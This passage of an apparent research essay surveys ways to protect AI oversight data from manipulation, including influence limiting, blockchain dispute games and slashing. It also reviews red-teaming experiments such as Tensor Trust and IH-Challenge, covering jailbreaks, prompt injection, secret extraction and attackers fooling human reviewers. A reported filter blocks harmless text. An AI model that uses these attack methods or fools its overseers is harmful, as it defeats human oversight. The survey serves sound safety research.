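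A learning algorithm sets $J$ (join) and $C$ (cut) based on the payoffs so far. If a pair's probability is 40 per cent, a join of 0.2 raises it to 52 per cent and a cut of 0.2 lowers it to 32 per cent.

The proof is by contradiction. If some honest group did badly, linking all its members to each other and cutting their links to everyone else would help a lot. But the learning algorithm does nearly as well as the best fixed adjustment of this kind, so the group can't be doing very badly. The argument applies to every honest group at once, including groups with incompatible tastes.

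If each user has had $k$ interactions on average, each dishonest user does the honest ones total harm of at most the order of $\rho k^{2/3}$. After 1,000 interactions per user, that is about $100\rho$, ignoring constant factors. Christiano also proves that no protocol can guarantee total harm below the order of $\rho k^{1/2}$, or about $32\rho$ here, because honest users have to suffer that much harm to identify a dishonest one statistically. The influence limiter caps the total harm, whereas here it keeps rising, though the harm per interaction shrinks towards zero.

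The guarantee becomes useful only after many interactions. In Christiano's main example, users do each other favours in which the giver loses 1 and the receiver gains $1+\varepsilon$ on average. If a share $\alpha$ of users are honest, the bound guarantees them a net gain only after about $(\rho/\alpha^2\varepsilon)^3$ interactions each, so halving the honest share multiplies the number required by 64. Christiano estimates that this means tens of thousands of interactions per user with plausible values, and thinks better bounds might reduce it to hundreds. At 100 labels a day, an overseer would need 200 working days to get through 20,000.

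Christiano's system also has to track who owes whom, so each user has a balance that rises when they help others and falls when others help them. Christiano first tried moving payoffs directly from one balance to another. Honest users could then run out, which blocked interactions even between honest people. Manipulators could cause this by hoarding the currency.

In the final version, a transfer can't take more than a fixed share of anyone's balance. Suppose the share is 10 per cent, $\rho$ is 1, and Alice loses 1 so that Bob gains 1. If both have a balance of 1, Bob pays Alice 0.05. If Bob has 0.1, he pays about 0.009, and if he has 0.01, he pays about 0.001. His balance never reaches zero, so the system never has to exclude him for lack of funds, but it gives less weight to his payoffs as his balance falls. The favour counts as 0 when their balances are equal and as −0.82 when Bob has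 0.1, so the system learns to arrange fewer favours for someone who never returns them.

The protocol assumes that users have verifiable identities. Christiano writes that its bounds are too loose to discourage someone who can easily create large numbers of accounts. One possible remedy is for newcomers to pay a deposit of at least $\rho$ before each interaction with an established user and get it back if the interaction goes well.

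The feedback is each user's report of their own payoff. Honest users can gain by understating it, so the protocol has to assume truthful reports instead of creating an incentive for them. Manipulation is a bigger problem, because an overseer who relies on a misleading label and never finds out will report a good payoff, and the system will connect them more closely to the person who misled them.

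### When every false claim needs an answer

An honest participant who wins every argument can still run out of money if they face too many at once. Blockchain designers have studied this problem closely. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain by repeating every calculation, which makes calculations on it expensive. In a system called an optimistic rollup, someone does the calculation elsewhere and posts the result with a stake. Anyone who disagrees can post a different result with their own stake, and the blockchain settles the dispute.

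The referee can settle a dispute over a long calculation by checking a single step. Suppose Daria claims to know the result of a billion steps and Charlie disputes it. Daria states the result halfway through, and Charlie says which half contains the error. They keep splitting the disputed part in the same way until, after 30 splits, one step remains, and the blockchain checks it. This resembles a debate that narrows to one small question, except that here the last answer is always correct, so an honest player who responds in time always wins.

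But an attacker can post hundreds of false results under different names. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes a resource exhaustion attack, in which honest parties would eventually get all their money back but can't afford to stay in until then.

A simple knockout tournament fails as a remedy, even though the winner among 301 entrants would play at most nine matches. Nehab and Teixeira (2022) explain why in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*. A dishonest entrant can submit the correct result, get drawn against an ally and lose on purpose. Honest entrants therefore can't let anyone else represent them, even someone who submits the same result.

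Nehab and Teixeira make every entrant commit at the start to the whole history of the calculation, including the machine's state after each step. The entrant does this with a hash, a short code that nobody can reproduce from a different history. Entrants with the same hash form a team, and any member can make the team's next move. The referee checks each move against the hash, so a dishonest member can't submit a false move. A dishonest member who stays silent does no harm as long as one honest member replies.

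The honest party's work then grows with the logarithm of the number of dishonest ones, each of whom pays their own costs. Nehab and Teixeira tested this on the calculation of a household electricity bill, which took about 10 billion instructions, with one honest program against 300 that cheated. The honest program won in 128 minutes when all the programs shared a single machine, and they estimated that it would take 72 minutes with separate processors. At eight minutes a match, 300 matches in a row would have taken 40 hours.

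### What each side pays

BoLD is the dispute protocol of Arbitrum, a rollup that relies on the Ethereum blockchain to settle disputes. It went live in February 2025, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025). In Arbitrum's old protocol, every honest party needed a separate stake. An attacker with $N$ accounts could also use one to back a false result and the rest to back the true one, then have the rest lose to the first as slowly as possible. This could delay everyone by roughly $2N$ challenge periods, or about 20 weeks with ten accounts and one-week periods. To prevent this, Arbitrum allowed only a selected group to take part.

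BoLD uses commitments to the whole history, much as Nehab and Teixeira do, so the true result needs only one stake no matter how many people support it. Honest parties can pool their money and continue each other's moves without having to trust each other.

Shoup, in *Fraud Proof Protocols*, calculates what the defence costs. Shoup is a co-author of BoLD. Let $T$ be the attacker's budget, $B$ the stake that each claim requires, and $P$ the cost of answering one false claim. The attacker can afford $T/B$ claims, so the defender needs at most

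$$C=\frac{T}{B}P+B$$

A larger stake means fewer false claims, but the defender has to post it too. The best stake is $B=\sqrt{TP}$, which means the defender needs $C=2\sqrt{TP}$. If the attacker has $T$ = 3 million ETH (Ethereum's currency) and $P$ is 1.3 ETH, the stake should be about 2,000 ETH and the defender needs about 4,000. The attacker loses roughly 750 ETH for every one the defender has to put up, and the defender gets their money back. Still, 4,000 ETH was worth $8 million at Shoup's exchange rate, which few volunteers could put up alone.

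Other designs need much less money but take longer. *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*, which presents a rival protocol called Dave, compares several of them. The table sets its estimates beside Shoup's:

| Protocol and source of estimate | Stake per claim | Expenses, repaid after a win | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refereed tournament, one level (*The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*) | 1 ETH | 1 ETH | 20 weeks |
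| Dave (*The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*) | 3 ETH | 7 ETH | 3 weeks |
| BoLD (*The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*) | 3,600 ETH | 150,000 ETH | 1 week |
| BoLD, one level (Shoup) | 2,000 ETH | 2,000 ETH | 1 week |

Shoup calls the comparison with BoLD unfair because it uses BoLD's multi-level version, even though Dave depends on a kind of cryptographic proof that BoLD's one-level version also uses. Each side is promoting its own protocol, but both agree that Dave is cheaper to defend and BoLD is faster.

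Cheap claims also let an attacker delay other users. Shoup calculated that one false claim in Dave costs the attacker 3 ETH and delays everybody's withdrawals by 1.75 days. If all Arbitrum's users were trying to withdraw, the delay would cost them about 200 ETH in lost interest. Shoup put the loss under ordinary conditions at only 1.4 ETH, so the right stake depends a lot on which case the designers want to guard against.

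*BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) describes how a defender can start with little money. The attackers' claims come in rounds, and the defender uses the stakes won in one round to pay for the next. If the number of disputes starts at one and doubles each round, seven rounds are enough for 127 challengers. An honest defender can risk all its winnings this way because it can't lose a dispute that it answers in time.

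The remaining weakness is the deadline, since a player who misses it loses. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* calculates that an honest party in BoLD has to post at most about 60 messages during a week-long challenge period. The attacker may try to keep these messages out of Ethereum's blocks (the batches in which it records messages) by paying more for the space. This would mean outbidding the honest party for nearly the whole block in about 1,000 of the week's 50,000 blocks. Human overseers are easier to stop from responding in time, because an attacker only has to send them more than they can read.

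### Why the last step has to be right

These guarantees depend on a referee that costs little to use and is never wrong when judging a single step. If the referee were right 99 per cent of the time, an honest player would have a 91 per cent chance of winning nine matches in a row. That chance would fall to 39 per cent if the referee were right 90 per cent of the time, and to 4 per cent if it were right 70 per cent of the time. An attacker could lower the honest player's chance further by adding more accounts, because the referee could make a mistake in each additional match.

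For a question about human values, the referee would be a person, and a persuasive attacker could manipulate that person at the last step, just as in a debate. On some questions, people would still disagree after full reflection, so no answer to the last step would be correct for everyone.

Committing to a whole history also fails for human judgement. It works on a computer because every honest machine goes through exactly the same states. Two careful reviewers who both reject the savings letter would write down different reasons, so their hashes would differ and the tournament would put them on opposing teams. They could then spend their stakes fighting each other.

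Some parts of alignment data suit a dispute game. A program can check whether the first line of a letter mentions the 12 per cent loss, or whether a piece of code passes a test. An overseer could challenge any number of false claims of this kind and be fairly sure of getting the stake back.

### Slashing for offences that leave proof

Slashing works best when the offence leaves proof that it happened. Suppose 100 participants hold equal stakes and a decision needs 67 votes. If two contradictory decisions pass, they have at least 134 votes between them, so at least 34 participants must have voted for both. Their signatures prove it, and the system can confiscate their stakes without relying on anyone's judgment.

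*The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) studies when attacks can be made expensive for the attacker without reducing the value of what honest participants own. The second condition matters because an attack can cause everyone to abandon a network, which makes all its tokens worthless.

They proved that no protocol can meet this standard against an attacker with at least a third of the stake if message delays have no known limit, because the attacker may be able to withdraw its stake before proof of the attack reaches everyone. If messages arrive within a known time and honest stakeholders stay online, some protocol can meet the standard against any attacker with less than two-thirds of the stake. If participants can go offline without notice, no protocol can meet it against an attacker with half or more, even when messages arrive promptly.

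Evidence against an overseer normally comes late. It might take a year for anyone to notice that a reviewer was approving misleading letters, and a reviewer who has already withdrawn their stake has none left to forfeit. A longer lock-up period would help, but it would also tie up honest people's money. An overseer who has been persuaded casts a single vote and believes in it, so the vote itself doesn't prove an offence.

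### Slashing for disagreement, and appeals

A system needs a verdict about who was right before it can punish bad judgement. *Accord* (2026) describes a court on a blockchain where jurors stake money on their votes. In its example, a client and a web developer dispute a payment of 2,000 USDC, a token worth about a dollar. Three jurors vote on the case, with a fee pool of 15 USDC. The two jurors who agree with the final ruling each get 7 USDC, plus a share of the stake the third juror forfeits.

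Either party has 72 hours to appeal. The court uses the final ruling to settle every round, so a juror who was outvoted at first can still be paid if a later panel agrees with them. This would help the lone reviewer who saw through the savings letter, provided somebody appealed. The client and the developer each have a reason to appeal, but the retired teachers would not be there to do so when reviewers voted on their letter.

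*Accord* defines the cost of controlling a ruling as the cost of acquiring a majority of the stake or of bribing jurors, whichever is lower, and warns users not to bring disputes worth more than that. An attacker who can persuade jurors doesn't need to do either. If finding an argument that fools most of them costs $50 of computing, the court is safe only for disputes worth less than $50.

A larger panel helps only if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong. If jurors judge independently and are each right 80 per cent of the time, the majority on a panel of three is right 90 per cent of the time, and the majority on a panel of nine is right 98 per cent of the time. If the attacker's argument cuts each juror's chance of being right to 40 per cent, those figures fall to 35 and 27 per cent. An appeal therefore has to give people something they lacked the first time, such as a week to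 think, an expert's advice or a copy of the letter without the attacker's comments.

### Comparing the designs

A system could also give every overseer one permanent vote, whatever their record. An attacker can't drain that influence, but overseers who have been fooled also keep their votes. This design requires verified identities, because otherwise the attacker would open thousands of accounts with permanent votes. In the table, the referee is whoever gives the verdict that decides payments, penalties or influence.

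| Design | Attack it stops | Assumption that fails if the attacker can persuade the referee |
|---|---|---|
| Capped loss per round | Ruin through a few bad rounds | Good judgement earns more than it loses, so the stake recovers |
| Influence that grows with accuracy | Harm from a limited number of false accounts | Later feedback shows who was right |
| Influence that cannot be lost | Driving honest overseers out of the vote | Most people who keep their votes judge well, if overseers act as the referee themselves |
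| Verified identity | Unlimited false accounts | Real people make different mistakes, so one argument won't fool most of them |
| Dispute game | Exhausting an honest party with false claims | The referee's check of the last step is correct |
| Slashing | Contradictory votes and, where checks exist, careless ones | The person who loses stake is the one who did wrong |
| Appeal to a slower panel | Hasty or bribed first verdicts | More time makes the verdict better |

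Of the designs in the table, only verified identity and permanent votes protect an honest overseer's influence when the final verdict is wrong. Peer prediction needs no final verdict, but it can reward mistakes that reviewers share. Separating money from votes would be a reasonable compromise. Overseers could earn or lose modest sums according to later verdicts, with a cap on each loss, and keep an equal vote unless someone proves they committed an offence such as voting twice. The lone reviewer of the savings letter would then lose a little money but could still vote against the next one.

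## Experiments that collect training data by attack

Rules about stakes and votes determine whose judgement counts, but only an experiment can show whether a contest produces data that improves a model's behaviour. The most informative tests of the trained model use material from outside the contest, because a model can learn to resist the attacks in its training data without improving elsewhere.

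### Paid writers against small models

The early studies used tasks with short answers that most people could check. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each crowdworker a passage and a label, such as "definitely incorrect". The worker had to write a sentence that fit the label but that a model would misclassify. The researchers ran three rounds, retrained the model after each one, and collected about 163,000 training examples. On passages from Wikipedia, the share of examples that exposed a confirmed model error fell from 18 per cent in the first round to 7 per cent in the third, and the average number of tries per passage rose from 3.4 to 7.4. Some of the models' improvement came from switching to a stronger model after the first round.

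The gains were uneven outside the collected data. Training on the new examples raised the model's accuracy on a separate test of numerical reasoning from 62 per cent to 81 per cent, but hardly changed its accuracy on tests of negation and misspelled words. Numbers appeared in 38 per cent of the first-round examples that Nie and colleagues analysed and 32 per cent of the second-round ones, so the model seems to have improved most on the kinds of problem that workers used most often to attack it.

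In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions about Wikipedia passages, either with a bonus for fooling one of two models or with no model present. All the groups saw the same passages and got the same base pay. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000, and 741 people wrote questions.

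Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial questions and worse on most other datasets. BERT, one of the models the workers had tried to fool, did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets after training on ordinary questions than after training on adversarial ones, and by more than ten percentage points on six of them. On a set of biomedical questions, it gave exactly the right answer 35 per cent of the time after ordinary training and 24 per cent after training on questions that had fooled it.

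The attackers' incentives explain much of this. Workers who wanted the bonus avoided questions that the model could answer. In Kaushik and colleagues' held-out sets, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. A model trained only on its failures gets few examples of the questions it used to answer well. A random sample of all the questions written to fool the model generally made better training data than the successful attacks alone.

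Wallace and colleagues (2021) later ran the method for longer in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, with 20 rounds of 550 examples each on a small set of passages. They compared data that workers wrote to fool a model updated after every round, data written to fool a fixed model, and data written without a model. Workers found it harder to fool the model over time only when the researchers kept updating it. Training on the data collected with the updated model led to 26 per cent fewer errors on an expert-written test set than training on the data collected without a model. This is a better result than Kaushik and colleagues', but the passages covered a much narrower range of material.

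In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research trained a classifier to block story continuations in which somebody gets hurt, aiming for a filter that would almost never fail. Contractors searched for injuries it missed, using a tool that suggested wording changes. Adversarial training doubled the average time they needed to find one with the tool, from 13 minutes to 26. This was a real gain against the kind of attack used in training, but the filter was still far from the reliability the researchers wanted. They later added a note to their announcement, acknowledging that its tone had been too positive for such mixed results. The filter also blocked harmless text. After a passage in which the narrator's face is cut, all four versions flagged a continuation that described only a mirror cracking.

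### Ten university teams

Chatbots make the problem harder because there are many acceptable answers to a prompt and many bad ones. *Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that Amazon ran for ten university teams. Five teams built bots that tried to get a coding assistant to write insecure programs or help with cyberattacks. The other five built the assistants, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. In each of four tournaments, every attacker held 200 conversations with every defender, with at most five messages from each side. The organisers removed conversations cut short by technical faults, which left 19,683.

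To stop a defender from winning by refusing everything, the organisers multiplied its success rate by the fourth power of its usefulness on ordinary tasks, measured as a fraction of the original model's. A defender that kept 90 per cent of its usefulness therefore lost about a third of its score. An attacker could also win by repeating one successful prompt with small changes, so the organisers multiplied its success rate by a measure of how much the wording of its successful attacks varied.

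To test the data, Goyal and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on conversations in which the defender had behaved acceptably:

| Test | Conversations used in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code, on prompts likely to produce vulnerable code | 9,942 | 72.6% | 86.0% |
| Refusal of requests for help with cyberattacks | 13,336 | 57.1% | 73.9% |

The reported improvements of 18.47 and 29.42 per cent are relative; in percentage points, the gains are 13 and 17. Both tests come from an outside benchmark, so some of what the model learned carried over. However, there was no comparison with a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples of secure code and sensible refusals, so it isn't clear how much the contest itself contributed. The refusal test also doesn't measure whether the model became more suspicious of harmless questions.

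Most attackers in the tournaments found vulnerable code easier to obtain than help with something malicious, and concentrated on it in the later stages. The share of conversations in which a defender gave malicious help fell from 12 per cent in the first tournament to 5 in the second and 4 in the third, while the share with vulnerable code rose from 19 per cent to 28 and then fell to 21. Goyal and colleagues suggest scoring attackers on each kind of failure and penalising those who neglect one.

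They also noticed that teams which used their best attacks early gave the defenders time to prepare. If only the last tournament had counted, a sensible attacker would have saved its best attack until then, and the defenders would have had no chance to learn from it. In a market for alignment data, prompt-writers would likewise hold back a discovery whenever they expected it to be worth more later.

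### Bounties for breaking the rules

OpenAI's experiment measures more clearly how training changes the effort an attack takes. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to follow an instruction hierarchy, which is a ranking of whom to obey when instructions conflict. The system's owner comes first, then the developer of the application, then the user, and finally any text the model reads while using a tool. If the owner has told the model to keep a PIN secret, the user can't override that by claiming to be the owner.

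The training attacks came from another language model, which had no safety training. It wrote a message, tried it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, checked whether GPT-5-Mini had followed the rule, and revised the message until it gave up or ran out of tries. The final message became a training example. The attacker's weights stayed fixed, so it did not learn between examples, but its attacks became harder during training because it was adjusting them to a defender that was improving.

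A short Python program checked whether each answer had broken the rule. Guo and colleagues chose tasks that a program could check and left out ordinary jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) because judging those is too subjective. In one of their examples, the rule bans the word "pixel" and the user asks for a definition of it. The model writes a long, careful answer about "picture elements" but mentions "pixels per inch" halfway through, which a text search finds at once but a tired reader could easily miss.

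Some tasks only appeared to require secrecy, such as one with a password that the owner had said was not confidential. Training on these tasks discouraged the model from refusing automatically. Without them, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1 to 95.7 per cent, but the helpfulness score on safety-related requests fell from 77 to 61 per cent.

The researchers then hired 127 people across the United States to attack the result. About half had bachelor's degrees, and their fields varied. Each person got ten assignments, each pairing one version of the model with one of 19 types of task. OpenAI put $30 per worker into a bounty for each pairing, to be shared among those who succeeded. Most pairings had 17 workers, so the bounty was usually $510. Workers had a reason to keep successful methods to themselves, since anyone who copied them would take a share of the bounty.

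| Model under attack | Assignments | Average attempts | Assignments in which the attack succeeded | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% | 91 |
| After training | 265 | 52 | 11.7% | 448 |
| After training, with a monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% | 607 |

The last column divides the average number of attempts by the success rate. The monitor was a second copy of the trained model that checked each answer for violations.

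After training, a successful attack took about five times as many attempts, and the workers' extra effort did not make up for the difference. The bounty rules may help to explain that effort. Successful workers split $510, so about six of the 17 would get $85 each at a success rate of 36 per cent, and two would get $255 each at 12 per cent. The prize for breaking the trained model was therefore about three times as large, a smaller increase than in the number of attempts needed.

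This is good evidence that training can make attacks harder for ordinary people with a few hours and a financial motive. It is much weaker evidence about more capable attackers. Requiring many attempts protects a system only if each attempt takes substantial effort, and a program can make 448 attempts with little effort. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed about 89 per cent of the time. Some tasks may be much harder than others, which would lower that figure, but a better attacker would have a higher chance of success at each attempt.

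Guo and colleagues also tested a stronger attacker, with less reassuring results. They took a version of GPT-5 with its safety training removed and rewarded it whenever it made the trained GPT-5-Mini break a rule, while GPT-5-Mini's weights stayed fixed. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate rose gradually on all three kinds of task. The monitor slowed this rise considerably. A defender that also kept learning might have done better, but Guo and colleagues leave that experiment for later. They suspect it would need rewards a program can check, because otherwise both models could drift towards satisfying the judge instead of following or breaking the rules.

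Outside the training tasks, the results were mostly encouraging. When the researchers put a safety policy in the owner's instructions, the rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 per cent to 0.7 per cent. On an internal set of prompt injections similar to the one behind the resignation email, the model resisted 100 per cent of attacks, up from 44 per cent. But that set was fixed, and the trained attacker's success rate was climbing, so the 100 per cent result does not show that the model is immune. Performance in ordinary use fell modestly. Graders preferred the model's answers to those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 71 per cent of the time before training and 66 per cent after it.

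### Attackers that settle on one trick

A trained attacker is useful for collecting data only if it keeps finding different failures. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) examined why such attackers tend to repeat themselves and whether a defender that keeps learning prevents this.

In each iteration, a 14-billion-parameter attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. A smaller model, the defender, answered them, and a classifier decided which answers were harmful. The attacker was rewarded only for successful attacks. Tava ran three versions of the experiment for 24 iterations. In the co-trained version, the defender learned from successful attacks after every second iteration. In the frozen version, the defender never changed. The half-step version matched the co-trained one, except that the attacker learned at half the rate.

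To measure diversity, Tava had another model turn each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Diversity is the average distance between the lists for attacks written for the same request, divided by the same average before training. A value of 1 means no change, and 0.5 means the average distance has halved.

| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity after 12 iterations | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
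| Diversity after 24 iterations | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| First iteration with diversity below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Attacks that beat the original defender after 12 iterations | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Attacks that beat the original defender after 24 iterations | 84% | 67% | 53% |

Updating the defender delayed the loss of variety by about six iterations but did not prevent it. Diversity in the co-trained run first rose, reaching 1.14 at iteration 7, then fell to about the same level as in the frozen run. Only the first half of Tava's experiment therefore fits the earlier finding from Self-RedTeam about attackers trained against a frozen defender.

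Halving the learning rate doesn't seem to prevent the loss of diversity either. The half-step attacker had kept nearly all its diversity after 12 iterations, but it had learned very little by then. Once it succeeded in 40 to 50 per cent of its attacks, its diversity averaged 0.75, compared with 0.93 for the co-trained attacker at the same success rate.

The way the attacker learned makes this outcome easier to understand. Training compared the 16 attacks on each request with one another. If $r_i$ is 1 when attack $i$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, its weight in training is

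$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the 16 results and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. If 4 attacks succeed, each success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so training mainly promotes a few winners. If 12 succeed, the weights are +0.58 and −1.73, and training mainly suppresses the few that failed. Nothing in the formula rewards an attack for being different.

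Small advantages can therefore build up. In the last six iterations of the co-trained run, attacks that began with the most common four words succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for other attacks. By the last four iterations, that opening accounted for 83 to 88 per cent of attacks. An overseer who reviewed 100 attacks at that stage would have seen about 85 with the same opening and learned very little about what else could break the model.

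Tava treats this explanation as likely but unproven, because the study didn't test it by changing the reward. Each version also ran only once. The co-trained and frozen runs had identical settings for the first two iterations, yet their diversity already differed by 0.16 at that point, so the length of the delay could easily differ in another run. Each defender update was also small, using at most 64 attacks. In the late rounds, the defender preferred the right answer in every training comparison that Tava checked, but the attacker's new prompts still beat it more than half the time. A defender with more training might do better.

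One remedy is to pay attackers for variety, as Amazon's organisers did, but they measured variety by wording, and Tava's results suggest that this can miss the problem. The overlap in three-word phrases between attacks on the same request hardly changed during training, while the distance between their meanings fell by almost half. An attacker could satisfy a rule about wording by expressing one idea in many different sentences. Having several independent attackers may help more. In the competition, conversations from different attacking teams were further apart in meaning than those from the same team, though only by about 10 per cent.

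### Who supplied the intended answers

All these experiments measure whether a model resists attack. They depend on somebody, or something, knowing the right answer.

| Experiment | Who attacked | Where the intended answer came from |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Crowdworkers | A label assigned in advance, which other workers checked when the model disagreed |
| Kaushik and colleagues | Crowdworkers | The person who wrote the question, with checks on about a fifth of questions |
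| Wallace and colleagues | Crowdworkers | The person who wrote the example, with a later check of the label |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Contractors | People who labelled passages for injuries |
| Goyal and colleagues | Bots built by universities | Defending bots, with a code analyser and experts as judges |
| Guo and colleagues | A model in training, workers in testing | OpenAI's ranking of instructions, with Python programs as judges |
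| Tava | A model | A classifier's verdicts, which no person audited |

The human judges disagreed more than the headline results suggest, even though no attacker was trying to fool them. In the competition, three experts in cybersecurity judged each conversation in which the analyser had found no vulnerable code. Goyal and colleagues give the votes for 3,900 conversations. A majority decided that the attacker had won in 593 of them, but the vote was two to one in 369 of those, so 62 per cent of the verdicts that a defender had failed would have been reversed if one expert in the majority had voted the other way. The instructions for judges had already been revised five times. The bots produced more than 96,000 conversations, including practice runs, but only the 20,000 or so from the official tournaments received labels.

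*Adversarial NLI* shows that overseers' mistakes matter more as the model improves. When a worker thought they had fooled the model, at least two people had to confirm the label before the example counted as a model error. In the first round, 29.7 per cent of all examples looked like model errors, and reviewers confirmed errors in 18.3 per cent of all examples. In the second, the figures were 16.6 and 8.1 per cent. Confirmed errors fell by more than half, but unconfirmed ones fell only from 11.4 per cent of examples to 8.5, so the share of apparent errors that went unconfirmed rose from 38 per cent to 51.

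This effect can occur even without a clever attacker. If people mislabel a fairly constant share of examples while the model makes fewer mistakes over time, a disagreement between them is increasingly likely to be the person's error. These errors also damage the data. Nie and colleagues found that confirmed examples were much more useful for training than unconfirmed ones, and that a model trained on the unconfirmed examples from later rounds did no better than chance.

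Some workers did have a reason to mislead the people checking them. Kaushik and colleagues paid 15 cents for every question that the model got wrong, so a worker could earn the bonus by marking a wrong answer as the right one. As in the inspection game, they had other workers check a sample, and they threw out all of a worker's questions if at least a fifth of those checked were faulty. This is a sensible precaution against careless or mildly dishonest crowdworkers, because a second reader can spot their false answers by looking at the passage. But a second reader of the savings letter might find every sentence true and approve it again. None of the seven experiments trained an attacker to get answers like that past the people checking them.

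## Contests with human defenders

In the data-collection experiments, researchers repaired the model after each round of attacks. In some contests, the players make the repairs themselves, so these contests give more direct evidence on whether people can keep up with attackers.

### A game in which defenders see every attack

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game that simulates a bank. Each player protects an account by writing instructions for a language model, which should reply "access granted" only to someone who enters the player's secret code. Other players try to get that reply without knowing the code. A successful attacker takes part of the account's balance, and a defender who survives an attack earns a small reward.

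A program decides who won by checking whether the model's whole reply is "access granted". Toyer and colleagues chose this simple test because checking more complicated rules can require expensive human judgement. Nobody can win by misleading the judge the way the red-teamer did with the savings letter. The game therefore tests whether people can write and repair a defence, but not whether they can recognise a bad answer.

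Each account has a history showing the full text of every attack on it, the model's reply and the result. The designers included this to help players repair their defences, but noticed that players also borrowed ideas from the attacks that had beaten them to use on others. Players at the top of the leaderboard reused attacks against weakly defended accounts, so the designers sorted accounts into three ranks and restricted what players could send to an account below their own rank.

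### Whether the repairs held

In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 563,349 attack records from the game, covering June 2023 to February 2024. About 416,000 were attacks on other players, and the rest were players' own tests. Attacks on other players succeeded 7.9 per cent of the time.

Chen and colleagues grouped near-identical attacks into families and counted a breach whenever a family first tricked an account's model into granting access directly. They found 12,531 breaches of 3,316 accounts. In only 27 per cent of cases did the owner do anything in the game during the following week, since many of the accounts were rarely used. The table shows what the owners who came back did:

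| Owner's response to the breach | Within an hour | Within a day | Within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a changed defence in place | 32% | 62% | 78% |
| Tested the attack on their own defence | 20% | 37% | 42% |
| Used the attack on another player | 15% | 37% | 45% |

The breach itself may explain only a small part of the 78 per cent. When Chen and colleagues compared breaches with failed attacks on the same accounts, a breach raised the chance that the defence changed within a day by only 3.3 percentage points. Many active players were probably revising their defences anyway.

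The revisions helped. Later attacks from the family that had breached an account succeeded 52 per cent of the time before a revision and 22 per cent afterwards, while their success rate against other defenders stayed at about 25 per cent. However, different accounts contribute to the before and after figures. Chen and colleagues made a stricter comparison using 203 breaches in which the same family attacked both the account and other defenders, before and after the revision. The family's success rate fell by 24.5 percentage points more against the revised account than against the others (95 per cent interval 13 to 36 points).

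The benefit was greater when later attacks closely resembled the original. The relative fall was 47 points for exact repeats of the text that had got in, and 17 points under the loosest definition of a family, which groups together texts that differ more. The estimates come from different sets of breaches, but they suggest that players fixed the particular attack they had seen more thoroughly than the weakness behind it. Even exact repeats still worked 36 per cent of the time after a change.

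This fits the weakest of the three meanings of keeping pace, in which a defence may lose a round as long as it recovers. Conditions for recovery were excellent, because players learned at once that they had lost and saw the text responsible. They also chose when to revise, and attackers chose whether to return, so better defences may not fully explain the fall in attackers' success.

### What victims did with the attacks

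To measure reuse, Chen and colleagues compared each attack a player received with up to five that the player had not received, which other players had sent during the previous day to accounts that used the same model and had similar balances. Within a week, players had sent somebody else 10.0 per cent of the attacks that had beaten them, compared with 0.03 per cent of the attacks they hadn't received.

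Players reused only 0.7 per cent of the attacks that had failed outright. They reused only 1.0 per cent of near-misses, in which the model's reply began with "access granted" but continued, so the game scored it as a failure. An assistant who didn't know the purpose of the study thought that 69 per cent of these near-miss replies granted access and another 29 per cent partly did. Players evidently went by the score, which people judging alignment data often don't have.

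Being attacked rarely turned a peaceful player into an attacker. Players who had made no attacks in the previous week were only 0.4 percentage points more likely to reuse an attack that had succeeded against them than one that had failed. Among players who had made at least 50, the difference was 17.4 points. Reuse had a large effect on the game as a whole. Of the attacks that Chen and colleagues traced, 9 per cent used text that the attacker had received before first using it. Among the successful ones, the share was 23 per cent.

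The same history that helped one player repair an account also put other accounts at risk. A market for alignment data would have this problem if the same people could judge submissions and write prompts. A judge who saw the trick that had fooled a colleague could learn to catch it, or could submit a version of it as their own. Chen and colleagues suggest describing the technique without giving the full text, or withholding the text until the owner has changed the defence. They offer these as ideas to test, since a vague description might also slow the repair. Public bounty programmes also have to decide what to disclose and when.

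The players were volunteers using models from 2023 to defend virtual money. People with real money at stake might repair their defences faster or reuse attacks more. The records include which attacks reached an account, but not whether its owner read them.

### Defences that nobody could change

A contest held for the 2024 SaTML conference on machine-learning security gave defenders no chance to recover. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes how teams tried to stop a model from revealing a six-character secret. A team could write instructions for the model, a short program to filter its answers, and instructions for a second model that also filtered them. Each part was limited to 512 characters.

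The contest drew 72 defences from 39 teams. The organisers tested whether each defended model could still answer ordinary questions, which excluded defences that refused everything. They accepted 44 defences and froze them. Attackers could practise on each defence as often as they liked using random secrets, then tried to extract the real secret in a scored phase. Attackers held 137,063 conversations in all, and every defence failed at least once.

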